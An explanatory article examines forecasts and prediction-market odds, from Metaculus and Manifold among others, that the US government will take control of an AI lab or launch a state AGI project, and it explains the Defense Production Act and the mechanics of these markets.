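# Forecasts and prediction-market odds that the US will nationalize an AI lab or run a state AGI project

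## What is being forecast and how the odds are made

Since 2020, forecasters and traders have estimated the odds that the United States government will take over an AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, buy shares in one, force one to work for it, or start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The estimates come from forecasting websites, markets where people bet on outcomes, and a workshop of experts, and they differ enormously. The workshop put nationalization at about 4%, while traders on the play-money site Manifold put "soft nationalization" at 78%, in estimates made within about two years of each other.

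Both numbers could be reasonable, because the forecasters were predicting different events. Most of the confusion about these odds comes from mixing up such events, so a percentage means little unless the reader knows which event it refers to.

### What the government might do

The government might take an equity stake by buying or receiving shares. A holding of 10% or 25% gives it a claim on profits and perhaps a vote, while the managers go on running the company. The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites a recent precedent, the Trump administration's stake in the chipmaker Intel. Even a single "golden share" can carry a veto over major decisions.

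The US government might order a lab to fill a federal contract before other customers' contracts, or to hand over its safety-test results. The owners would keep the company, and the lab would have to do only what the order requires.

Operational control goes further, with officials deciding what the company trains, who may use the result and when it goes on sale. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) cites the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the 2008 financial crisis as a precedent for government say over directors and top executives. Most people picture full ownership when they hear "nationalization", and the paper's example of that is the railroad company Conrail in 1976.

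A government-led AGI project is a separate possibility, usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It could absorb the private companies, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024, or it could run in a national laboratory or through contractors while every AI company stayed privately owned.

Some of these events require others, and an event cannot be more likely than one it requires. Full ownership of a company includes an equity stake in it, so the odds that the government fully owns a given company by a given date should never be higher than the odds that it holds a stake of any size by then. No such rule connects an equity stake with a state AGI project, so a forecaster could think either one likely and the other close to impossible.

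### Soft and hard nationalization

Cheng and Katzke, who work on AI governance, argued against picturing nationalization as one dramatic takeover. They define soft nationalization as a process in which the government increases its control over AI companies one policy lever at a time, without necessarily taking full ownership. They use "total nationalization" for the traditional kind, more commonly called hard nationalization, which means a government "taking over full ownership and control" of private companies.

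Their list of levers has thirteen groups. Under the lightest, a company reports its large training runs (the long computations that produce a new model) or accepts a permanent government liaison. Under stronger ones, its researchers need security clearances, it needs permission before a training run, or an official sits on its board. Under the strongest, the government allocates computing power itself or drafts researchers into its service. The list also includes a majority shareholding, so there is no clear line between soft and hard nationalization.

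Cheng and Katzke expect levers rather than a takeover, mainly because they think levers would be enough. Officials can use rules and contracts to keep a technology from China or to get military work done, and owning the company would add little. A takeover would also be expensive and slow. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when the paper came out, their AI labs were closely tied to the rest of the business, and shareholders would fight a takeover. American policymakers also tend to believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI, so they are unlikely to risk ending it.

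The argument about size and entanglement works better for Google than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which have no search engine or office software attached. The paper acknowledges that taking over only the labs is more plausible than taking over their parent companies. It also treats hard nationalization as a last resort. In one of its scenarios, set in 2035, the government buys out a biotech startup whose AI has made it easy to design bioweapons. The essay in The Cairo Review reaches much the same conclusion two years later: "Hard nationalization remains a crisis option. Soft nationalization is already underway."

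That last claim is hard to test because it is unclear how little government involvement counts as soft nationalization. Most American industries have reporting duties, inspections and government contracts, and nobody thinks of them as nationalized. Readers raised this fair objection when the paper appeared. Someone who counts mandatory safety reports as soft nationalization will think it arrived in 2023, while someone who requires government directors on the board could think it still hasn't happened in 2035. Their odds might be 90% and 15% even if they agree about what the government will do.

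### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 is the law that comes up most often in these forecasts. Congress passed it during the Korean War to let the president direct private industry for national defense. It now has three working parts, which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes.

Title I lets the government compel companies to act, routinely through priority orders, which require them to fill the government's orders before those of other customers. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that a priority order to an AI company would get the government the same model as everybody else, only sooner. Title I also lets the president make a company accept a contract it does not want, and allocate materials, services and facilities on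 conditions he chooses. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its limits are uncertain. In particular, lawyers disagree on whether the government can demand a product that a company does not already make. Ordering an AI company to retrain a model would therefore be much harder to defend in court than demanding an existing model on new terms.

Title III lets the government support production needed for national defense through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to gather information from industry.

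None of the three lets the government confiscate a company. The original act also allowed it to requisition property, under Title II, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group. A president who wanted to seize an AI company would need some other legal authority.

The government has already applied the DPA to AI in its mildest form. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on AI safety and security. Section 4.2 used the information-gathering power in Title VII to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs and on who held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and how they protected them. Developers also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Owners of very large computing clusters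 had to report them as well. The interim threshold for a general-purpose model was 10^26 computing operations in training. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, noted that the duties might not apply to most AI systems.

The question "Will the government use the DPA on an AI company?" could arguably have been answered Yes in 2023 because of Biden's reporting rules, although they took no shares, directors or product decisions away from any company. The threat that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made against Anthropic in February 2026 probably concerned Title I, which Rozenshtein calls "an enormous escalation" from those rules. Forecasters therefore need to know which title of the DPA a question refers to.

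The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reports that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome. In 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which includes some similar tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the new order expands voluntary government oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing.

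Most of the DPA's powers were also due to expire, on September 30, 2026. The August 2 text of a stopgap spending bill moved that date to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026), and the bill became law in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). The administration was still using the act on October 8, when it announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

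Congress has renewed the DPA at least 53 times, and both lapses in the past forty years ended in renewal, so the act's expiry date is probably not a strong reason to lower a forecast of a DPA order. A House bill, approved 41 to 0 in committee in April 2026, could matter more. It would extend the act to 2031 but restrict the Title I priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The president would then have to declare an emergency before sending an AI company a priority order.

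### How opinions become a percentage

Metaculus is a forecasting website where people enter probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Its headline figure, the community prediction, is the median, or middle value, of each person's latest forecast, with newer forecasts given more weight. Under its published formula, the *n*th forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to e^√*n*. With 100 forecasters, the newest forecast weighs about nineteen times as much as the fiftieth.

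A single extreme forecast, such as 99%, will usually move the median very little. But the formula uses the order of forecasts and does not account for their age, so the newest forecast on a neglected question may be from the previous year. Readers can't tell this from the headline number alone.

On Manifold, people trade Yes and No shares for points called mana, which have no cash value. They usually trade against a formula rather than each other. In a simple version, a pool that holds 100 Yes shares and 100 No shares shows a probability of 50%, and a 50-mana bet on Yes raises it to about 69%. If the pool holds 1,000 of each, the same bet raises it only to a little over 52%. The percentage on a small market can therefore reflect just the last trader's opinion until someone else corrects it. Traders do care about their balances and reputations, and many are careful, but they have less to lose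 than people who bet their savings.

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money prediction markets. Kalshi is a federally regulated US exchange, and Polymarket developed as a cryptocurrency platform. Both list event contracts, which typically pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

Suppose such a contract costs 40 cents. A buyer who believes the event has probability *p* expects to get back *p* × $1, so they break even at *p* = 0.40. Someone who thinks the probability is 55% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, and buys. Someone who thinks it is 25% can buy the opposite side, No, for 60 cents. No pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, which this person thinks is 75% likely, so the expected gain is again 15 cents. Buying on either side moves the price, and when the two sides balance at 40 cents, people read the price as a 40% probability.

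A contract's price only approximates the probability of the event. If the best offer to buy is 30 cents and the best offer to sell is 50, a site may display 40% even though nobody has traded at that price. Fees and the wait for payment also distort prices. If a contract trades at 4 cents with two years to run, a trader who is certain the event won't happen can pay 96 cents for No and collect $1 at the end, a return of about 2% a year. A savings account may well do better, unless the exchange pays interest on open positions. Long-running contracts on unlikely events can therefore stay overpriced even when most traders know it, and several of the nationalization contracts are of this kind.

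Workshops produce odds without a market price. The organizers pick the participants, describe a situation to them, let them argue, and collect their probabilities. This works for events that no market would list, and the participants can explain their reasoning. But the result depends on a few invited people, who usually gain nothing by being right.

Workshops and forecasting sites also ask for conditional forecasts, which apply only if some other event happens. For example, if forecasters give a state AGI project a 30% chance on the condition that AGI arrives in the United States by 2035, and give that arrival a 50% chance, the chance of both is 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%. The unconditional probability of a state project is that 15% plus the chance that there is a state project but AGI doesn't arrive in the United States by 2035. A trader on Kalshi has to price in both possibilities, while a forecaster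 answering the conditional question can ignore the second.

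## Metaculus forecasts of government control and a state AGI project

Since 2020, Metaculus forecasters have predicted when a state AGI project might begin, and since June 2025 they have also estimated the chance that the US government takes control of an AI company. In mid-2026 they put the chance of government control before 2029 at a little under one in four. They gave a government project about a one in nine chance of building the first AGI, even though they expected a crash program to begin around early 2028.

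### Control of a company before 2029

The most direct question is Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company or ...* (2025), which also covers AI projects. It opened on June 11, 2025 and runs to the end of 2028. The community prediction was 20% in October or November 2025, from 82 forecasters. By June 4, 2026 it was 23%, from 111 forecasters, according to a list of related questions on the page for Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*.

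The rise from 20% to 23% understates the change in yearly risk, because less time was left for the event to happen. If the risk is the same every year, 20% over a little more than three years is about 7% a year, while 23% over two years and seven months is nearly 10% a year. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic came between the two readings and may explain some of the change. The arrival of new forecasters, who made up about a quarter of the total by June, may also explain some of it.

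The word "any" makes this event broader than what most people mean by nationalization. Going by the title, control of a small startup would count as much as control of OpenAI, and so would control of a single project inside a company that otherwise stayed independent. Full ownership surely counts as "control", and an order to deliver an existing model sooner probably shouldn't, but it's unclear from the title whether a golden share or a few government directors would be enough. The 23% is therefore a poor estimate of the odds that the government will own OpenAI or Anthropic by 2029, but it is an upper bound on them, since owning either company would mean controlling it.

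Metaculus opened questions about milder government powers on the same day. They probably all belong to the series that ChristianWilliams announced a day later in *Forecast AI 2027* (2025), which tests the claims of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario, AI agents start to automate AI research in 2027, the United States and China race each other, and government oversight tightens. People who answer these questions have probably read the scenario and may expect faster AI progress than most people do.

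The Metaculus question *Will the US government mandate security clearance from the employees that lead ...* (2025) is about the research leads at three top labs. Another, *Will the United States government have formal veto power on the deployment ...* (2025), is about frontier AI, the most advanced models. In October 2025, Metaculus also had a forecast on compulsory safety checks.

| Event | Deadline | Community prediction | Forecasters | Date of reading |
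|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory security clearances for research leads at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic | End of 2027 | 40% | 60 | August 2025 |
| Federal law, regulation or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models | January 19, 2029 | 25% | 114 | October 2025 |
| US government control of any US AI company or project | End of 2028 | 23% | 111 | June 2026 |
| Formal US government veto over the deployment of frontier AI | End of 2027 | 10% | 128 | October 2025 |

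Forecasters disagreed most about the clearances, where the middle half of their answers ran from 24% to 55%. They agreed much more closely on the veto, where the middle half ran from 8% to 15% in June 2025, when only 18 people had answered. Four months later, after another 110 people had answered, the median was still 10%.

Oddly, control got better odds than a veto, a weaker power. Control's later deadline explains part of the gap. At the yearly rate implied by the 20% reading, the chance of control by the end of 2027 would be about 14%, still above the veto's 10%. The rest of the gap could exist because the government could gain control of one company through a single bargain or emergency, while a formal veto over frontier AI sounds like a standing rule for the whole industry, which would probably need a statute or regulation.

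Metaculus also has a group of questions on whether particular AI companies will be nationalized before 2030. It ought to be the most useful forecast on the site because it separates one company from another, but it had only three forecasters on June 20, 2026, so any percentage from it is one person's opinion. When a question has two forecasters, the published formula gives the newer forecast 60% of the weight, which makes it the community prediction. When there are three, the community prediction is the middle forecast.

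### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, asked forecasters for a date instead of a probability in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* The question opened on July 20, 2020, and can stay open until 2050. The median forecast was November 22, 2027, in late October 2025, with 89 forecasters, and February 19, 2028, by late July 2026, with 91.

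*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020), a paper independent of Metaculus, gives a rough estimate of how big a state AGI project would have to be. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each took about 0.4% of US economic output, or around $80 billion a year at 2020 output. Large scientific projects cost far less. The Human Genome Project, for example, spent about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars.

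Levin and Maas admit that there is no sharp line, but they suggest a budget ten to a hundred times that of existing projects, which no private company and only a few of the richest states could afford. Massive funding and strategic urgency would make the project comparable to the Manhattan Project. It could be spread over many sites rather than housed in a secret desert town, or consist of covert government support for private labs.

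By that standard, an ordinary federal research program would not count as a launch, but a very large secret subsidy to OpenAI might. Comparing a government project with private budgets was easier in 2020, when, as Levin and Maas noted, no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. AI companies have since grown so much that size alone no longer distinguishes a government crash program from a company's own plans.

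The median date also does not show how uncertain the forecasters were. In the July 2026 reading, the middle half of the forecast ran from July 10, 2026 to July 2033. Another quarter of the probability fell after July 2033, including the chance that no such project ever starts.

The early end of that range, July 10, 2026, is suspicious because it had passed or was very close when the forecast was read, and the question was still open. Nearly a quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had gone by without a launch that Metaculus recognized. Some forecasters may think a secret project is already under way. More likely, many of them answered years ago and never updated their forecasts, which would fit with the number of forecasters growing by only two in nine months.

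A reader can roughly correct for this by dropping the 25% of probability assigned to dates that have already passed and rescaling the rest. The new median is the date with 62.5% of the original probability before it. That date falls between February 2028 and July 2033, probably around 2030, which is a more sensible reading of the forecast than early 2028.

### Who builds the first AGI

The government could launch an AGI project without being the first to reach AGI. Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI ...* (2021) is about whether the group that gets there first will be "part of a government project". It opened on November 5, 2021. Around the turn of 2025, the community prediction was 10%, from 90 forecasters, with the middle half of forecasts between 6% and 15%. The prediction was 11.2% in late October 2025, from 94 forecasters, and 11% by late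 July 2026, from 97.

The weighting formula gives some reason to think this forecast isn't just stale, even though it has barely moved and the question gets little activity. If none of the first 90 people had updated, the seven newcomers would hold about a third of the total weight by July 2026. If all seven had given high answers, the median would have risen to about 15%. At least some of them must therefore have agreed that a government project was unlikely to be first.

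Metaculus' companion question about a "nationalized organization" had a median of 12% and a mean of 14.3% from 69 forecasters on December 31, 2024. Strictly, the median shouldn't exceed the 10% for government projects in general, because a nationalized organization's AGI work would normally be a government project too. But different people answered the two questions, and a two-point difference is well within random variation for groups of this size. Some forecasters may also have been thinking of a state-owned company, in China for instance, that does its research as a commercial business.

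Metaculus forecasters gave government slightly higher odds in *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023). Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In July 2025, forecasters gave government a 15% chance and for-profit companies 76%. They gave non-profits and open-source communities 5% each, universities 4%, and everyone else 1%.

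Those figures add up to 106%, although only one type of group should be able to come first. Dividing each figure by 1.06 lowers the government's share to about 14%. An error of this size is a reason not to make much of the difference between 15% here and 11% for the first AGI. The difference could still be real, since AI may take years to transform the economy after the first AGI exists, and governments could step in during that time.

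The separate AGI questions have the same problem to a greater degree. MaxR, another Metaculus user, wrote a version about universities. In October 2024, forecasters gave for-profit corporations 89%, government projects and non-profits 10% each, and universities 4%, for a total of 113%. Some of the excess may be legitimate because the categories here can overlap. If the Pentagon hired Anthropic to build AGI, the research group would belong to both a company and a government project. Forecasters who expect this kind of partnership could give high odds to both.

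All of these forecasts are conditional on AGI or transformative AI arriving, because nobody can identify who built the first one until it exists. Metaculus has scheduled the government-project question to be settled at the end of 2099. If there is a 70% chance of AGI before 2040, and the 11% applies to that period, the chance that a government project builds the first AGI by then is about 8%.

The question also covers only the group's status when it builds AGI. It would presumably still resolve No if the government seized a lab a month later, or if a huge government project reached AGI second. The 11% therefore excludes some of the most plausible routes to state control, including a takeover that officials decide on only after seeing what AGI can do.

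Forecasting questions about AGI also need a way to decide whether it has arrived. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site run by the American think tank RAND, relied on official announcements. Its question *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has ...* (2025) opened on December 19, 2025 with a deadline of July 31, 2026. To resolve it Yes, a government had to formally announce that it, or an organization based in or affiliated with its country, had achieved AGI. The announcement had to use the term "AGI" or its full form, and "superintelligence" would not count. A US official's declaration that OpenAI had achieved AGI would have resolved the question Yes even if OpenAI were entirely private, so the odds on this question can't stand in for the odds of a state AGI project.

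### How a project can start soon and still lose

Timing is probably the main reason that a crash program beginning around 2028 is given only an 11% chance of success. Levin and Maas put the length of the Manhattan Project at about three and a half years and Apollo at eight years at most. A project that started in February 2028 and moved as fast as the Manhattan Project would finish in August 2031. In late July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, from about 1,900 forecasters, was that the first general AI system would arrive on November 8, 2030, so the government would be nine months too late. If 2030 is the better estimate for the launch, the government would be even later.

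This comparison could easily change, though, because forecasters moved the median date for the first general AI system by more than two years within about five weeks. On June 20, 2026, the median was February 2033, and by that forecast the same government project would have finished first by a year and a half. A government could also save time by absorbing the leading labs, as Aschenbrenner predicted, because it would then start from the most advanced models.

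The chance that a large government project builds the first AGI is the chance that one starts in time multiplied by its chance of winning once it has started. If forecasters put the chance of a timely start at 60%, their overall forecast of 11% implies an 18% chance of winning. If they put it at 50%, the implied chance is 22%. Both figures would be lower if forecasters reserve part of the 11% for smaller government projects, which could also reach AGI first. A chance of one in five or lower would not be surprising for a project that starts late and competes with several well-funded companies.

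Governments can also start AGI projects too early. Levin and Maas describe the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. The science was nowhere near ready. They imagine a future in which states attempt ten such sprints and nine are premature. A forecaster who expects many failures should therefore expect the first project to launch early but give any one project low odds of success.

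One state's AGI project may well provoke another's. Levin and Maas argue that a state that thinks it can sprint to AGI will assume its rivals can too, and will start before it is sure the science is ready. An American project would then have to compete with a Chinese one as well as the private labs.

Neither forecast is specific to the United States. Judging by their titles, a Chinese project could count as both the launch and the first AGI. If these forecasters are right, the chance that a US government project builds the first AGI is at most 11%, and it would be 5% or 6% if a Chinese government project were equally likely to do so.

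## Play-money markets on Manifold

In September 2025, traders on the play-money site Manifold gave a 23% chance that the US government would take over a major AI lab before 2029. That autumn, Metaculus forecasters gave a similar 20% chance of government control of any AI company. But prices on Manifold's many other nationalization markets range from 10% to 79%. Any user can open a market, write its rules and later settle it, so several markets cover nearly the same event in different words, often with only a handful of traders each.

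### The main markets

The Manifold market with the most traders, *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*, stood at 21% on February 1, 2026, with 88 traders and a deadline of 2030. Control means dominant "direct managerial authority" over the company or its most advanced models, but the examples go well beyond what most people would call nationalization. The market would resolve Yes if the National Security Agency copied a leading OpenAI model, if officials forced the company to shut down, or if there were credible reports that officials were consistently steering the CEO's major decisions. A special contract with the government would not count as control.

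The price on Manifold fell from 37% on November 30, 2024, when the market had 67 traders, to 30% by April 13, 2025. Manifold also records a 15-point rise on June 4, 2024, when Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting a government AGI project. The essays did not announce a policy, so traders were presumably reacting to the argument or to how many people they knew found it convincing.

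The 23% price comes from Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029*, which had nine traders on September 13, 2025. It resolves Yes if the federal government "assumes ownership or control" of a leading lab. Its description gives the 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as an example of nationalization. The government ran those companies without buying out all their shareholders, so less than full ownership would probably count.

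Manifold's *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* depends on whether leading news networks or the government call the event a nationalization. A complete takeover might therefore not count if it were given a milder name, and a modest deal might count if the networks described it as nationalization. The market also resolves Yes if the US government creates a project that becomes the country's leading AI lab, even if every company stays private. Ties like those between the government and its military contractors don't count.

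| Event | Deadline | Price | Traders | Date of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government owns or controls a major AI lab | Before 2029 | 23% | 9 | September 13, 2025 |
| US government controls OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 21% | 88 | February 1, 2026 |
| OpenAI nationalized, or the DPA applied to it | Mid-2030 | 31% | — | January 31, 2025 |
| First US lab nationalized, or a government project leads | 2030 | 31% | 3 | January 17, 2025 |
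| A top US lab nationalized | End of 2030 | 42% | — | January 31, 2025 |
| A top US lab nationalized (later reading) | End of 2030 | 65% | 39 | June 2026 |
| US or UK nationalizes any frontier lab | 2035 | 44% | — | January 31, 2025 |

The prices for January 31, 2025 come from a list of related markets on Manifold. The 65% comes from *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* on CoinRithm, a site that republishes market prices. The rise from 42% to 65% is large given that a year and a half had passed without a nationalization, leaving less time before the deadline.

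The market on OpenAI and the Defense Production Act would presumably resolve Yes after a single priority order, which is very different from nationalization. The 31% is therefore at most a ceiling on the odds that the government nationalizes OpenAI by mid-2030.

### Soft and hard nationalization, company by company

Manifold user Nathan Young opened a market in December 2024 that lists what would count as "soft nationalization," because the term is vague. Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* has separate prices for soft and hard nationalization of each company by January 1, 2030.

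Hard nationalization can happen in two ways. The government might acquire majority ownership and voting rights, through a purchase, a forced conversion into a state enterprise, or absorption into an agency. Or it might exercise comprehensive control without owning the company, for which most of the following should hold:

- All personnel become federal employees with security clearances.
- The government appoints the executives or has to approve them.
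- The government owns and classifies all the company's research and intellectual property.
- The government is the only legal distributor of its products.

Hard nationalization automatically counts as soft. Otherwise, soft nationalization requires federal control in at least two of three categories, and meeting any one condition satisfies a category. The management category covers permanent government liaisons with broad oversight authority, two or more voting board seats for government appointees, and federal approval of executives. The operations category includes licenses for large training runs, security clearances for some researchers, advance approval of foreign customers, and cybersecurity rules stricter than the industry standard. The financial category covers special shares with a veto, more than 25% of the voting shares, and a profit cap or mandatory profit-sharing.

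Strict cybersecurity rules and a permanent liaison with broad authority would together meet Young's definition of soft nationalization, though a lab could accept both without its customers noticing. Buying 40% of a lab's voting shares would not meet it alone, because that satisfies only the financial category. On December 15, 2025, seven traders on Manifold's *US govt owns >=5% equity in OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta* gave a 10% chance that the federal government would own at least 5% of one of those companies or xAI by 2026. The government could easily take such a stake without any of the companies meeting Young's definition.

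The rules also seem to contain a copying error. The test for soft nationalization names OpenAI even though it applies to every company. Read literally, it would settle Anthropic's soft nationalization market if OpenAI came under federal control. Traders probably read "OpenAI" as the company in question, since they priced the companies differently.

The prices on September 13, 2025, when nine people had traded, were:

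| Company | Soft nationalization | Hard nationalization |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier AI company | 78% | 47% |
| OpenAI | 49% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 39% | 19% |
| xAI | 56% | 30% |
| Another frontier AI firm | 64% | 39% |

Google DeepMind has the lowest odds in both columns, which fits Cheng and Katzke's argument that a lab inside a huge company is harder to take over. "Another frontier AI firm" has higher odds than any named company, probably because it covers many firms. To qualify, a firm must develop models with more than a trillion parameters, over $10 million of training compute and more than 10^24 computing operations.

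These prices are consistent with each other only if nationalizations tend to happen together. If the five hard outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 80%, but traders put it at 47%. The five hard prices add up to an expected 1.34 nationalizations, counting all the other firms as one. Dividing that by 0.47 gives an average of nearly three in the cases where the government takes over at least one. The same calculation for soft nationalization gives a little over three.

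That is believable for soft nationalization, because a licensing law or a clearance rule would normally apply to the whole industry. For hard nationalization, it means that the government usually takes over most of the industry once it starts. A Manhattan Project that merged the labs would do that, but a rescue of one bankrupt company or a seizure after one accident would not. It seems at least as likely that the prices for individual companies are too high.

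### A public Manhattan Project in the US or China

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) posted about 30 questions in *You should forecast the future of AI* to get people with confident opinions about AI to commit to numbers. A Manifold user turned one of the questions into Manifold's *[Carlini questions] US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan Project"*.

It resolves Yes if either government invests at least $10 billion, or the equivalent, in a single project with an AI-related goal, such as AGI or AI safety. Nationalizing an AI lab worth more than $10 billion would count, as would forcing several smaller labs to merge, but spreading $10 billion in grants among many academics would not.

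The $10 billion threshold is low for a Manhattan Project. At Levin and Maas's figure of $80 billion a year, it would cover about six weeks. One trader remarked "oh wow 10B is nothing" and bought 5 mana of Yes. A Chinese project alone could also resolve the market to Yes, and the project need not attempt AGI.

| Created | April 7, 2025 (5 traders) | April 19, 2026 (7 traders) |
|---|---|---|
| By 2026 | 34% | 8% |
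| By 2027 | 49% | 42% |
| By 2028 | 54% | 59% |
| By 2029 | 60% | 70% |
| By 2030 | 75% | 77% |

The earlier column shows Manifold data from April 2025. Prices and trading volume were the same on December 15, 2025 as in April 2026, so apparently nobody traded in those four months.

The deadline for "by 2026" is also unclear. Carlini planned to remind people of their answers each January from 2026 to 2030, which suggests the start of each year, but the market stays open until 2031, which suggests the end. If the deadline was January 2026, the 8% in April 2026 was left over from a question already decided. If it is the end of 2026, traders thought a project unlikely that year but gave it a 34-point higher chance of existing a year later, with no obvious reason for the jump.

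Odds were much lower when Congress had to act, at least over a short period. In February 2025, Manifold traders gave an 8% chance that Congress would fund a Manhattan-style AI initiative by June 30 of that year.

### Whether the prices fit together

When markets share the same rules, a later deadline can't have lower odds than an earlier one, and "any company" can't have lower odds than a specific company. Under Young's rules, soft nationalization also can't be less likely than hard nationalization. The prices on Young's market and the Carlini market meet these constraints.

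The market on the first US lab to be nationalized also passes, but less convincingly. On January 17, 2025, its prices were 10% for both 2025 and 2026, 20% for 2027, 31% for each year from 2028 to 2030, and 50% for each year from 2031 to 2035. Read as cumulative odds, these imply no chance of a first nationalization in 2029 or 2030 and a 19% chance in 2031. This is probably because nobody had traded the later years. New Manifold markets usually open at 50%, and three traders had bet only 73 mana across all twelve options.

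In January 2025, Manifold markets gave a 44% chance that the US or UK would nationalize any frontier lab by 2035 and a 42% chance that a top US lab would be nationalized by 2030. If "nationalize" means the same in both, the first chance should be at least as high as the second, because it also includes the UK, smaller frontier labs and about five more years. It was only two points higher, although the extra years alone would raise the 42% to about 60% if the yearly risk stayed constant.

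The odds that the US government will control OpenAI before 2030 should also be at least as high as the odds of hard nationalization by then, because majority ownership would almost certainly bring control. Both stood at 21%, although Young's price was from September 2025 and the control price was from February 2026. Together, the prices imply no chance of control without hard nationalization, even though the NSA copying a model or officials shutting the company down would count as that.

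In January 2025, traders gave a top US lab a 42% chance of nationalization by 2030 but gave any US lab only 31%. These odds can be consistent because the two markets have different rules. The 31% market requires the government or the news networks to use the word "nationalization", so the government might take control of a top lab without that market resolving Yes. If the rules were the same, a trader could buy Yes on any lab for 31 mana and No on a top lab for 58, and collect at least 100 mana for the 89 spent. Under the actual rules, the trader could lose both bets.

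The 23% for a major lab before 2029 and the 47% for hard nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 are harder to reconcile. Both are from September 13, 2025, and each market had nine traders. One more year at the same yearly risk would raise 23% to about 29%. The rest of the gap would have to come from "any frontier company" covering more firms than "major AI lab". But the first market's criterion, "ownership or control", is, if anything, easier to satisfy than Young's definition of hard nationalization. More likely, the two small groups of traders disagreed.

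A broader market raises further doubts about Young's prices. On October 30, 2025, 36 traders on Manifold's *Will a public USA company be nationalized by EOY 2040?* gave a 30% chance that the government would nationalize any publicly traded US company other than a bank. A government stake above 50% would probably count. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private then, so this doesn't strictly contradict the 47%. But Young's traders also gave a 39% chance of hard nationalization by 2030 to the "other" frontier firms, many of which belong to public companies such as Meta and Microsoft. That 39% is hard to reconcile with 30% by 2040, unless Young's traders had private startups in mind or expected the government to nationalize a lab without its parent company.

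### What a price set by seven or nine people is worth

The price in Young's market reflects the opinions of only a few traders. On January 3, 2025, Manifold had "any company, soft nationalization" at 78%, with seven traders. Its backers had more than tripled the subsidy that makes it more profitable to correct a wrong price. The price was still 78% on September 13, 2025, with nine traders, and 78.6% in June 2026, with twelve, according to CoinRithm's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*. Because the deadline was getting closer, the constant price implies that the risk rose from about 26% a year to about 36%. That rise probably does not reflect a considered judgment by traders who were following events.

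Between the June 26, 2025 and September readings on Manifold, the number of traders rose from eight to nine and total trading rose by exactly 100 mana. Only the price for hard nationalization of xAI changed, falling from 31% to 30%. These changes appear to come from a single trade. The other prices on the September list reflected the opinions of people who had traded months earlier.

Errors can also last a long time in thin markets. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) studied 817 Manifold markets, moving prices up or down by 5 percentage points at random on hundreds of them and leaving the others alone for comparison. A quarter of the change had disappeared after a week, and more than half remained after 60 days. In markets with fewer traders than the median, prices recovered 17% of the change in a week, compared with 33% in the rest.

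Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and those due to resolve after 2025, though they acknowledge that very long-dated markets may be easier to manipulate. The date limit would have excluded all of the nationalization markets, and the trader minimum would have excluded several. A mistaken or deliberately misleading bet could therefore distort the odds in these markets for even longer than the experiment suggests.

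The main argument for play-money markets is their track record. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 6,272 resolved Manifold markets about events outside their creators' own lives. The events happened only 0.9 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, although the median market had just 12 traders besides its creator, so small crowds can apparently be accurate on average. Manifold says its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average.

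But these averages come mostly from short markets. The median market in the study by Chen and colleagues closed after about 33 days, and the final price could include news that had nearly settled the question. A trader in 2025 had no comparable news about 2030. Even the final prices were too close to 50%. On the study's fitted curve, events priced at 21% happened about 13% of the time. This suggests that low prices on Manifold are more often too high than too low, but it doesn't justify changing the OpenAI price from 21% to 13%, since nobody knows whether the same correction works four years ahead.

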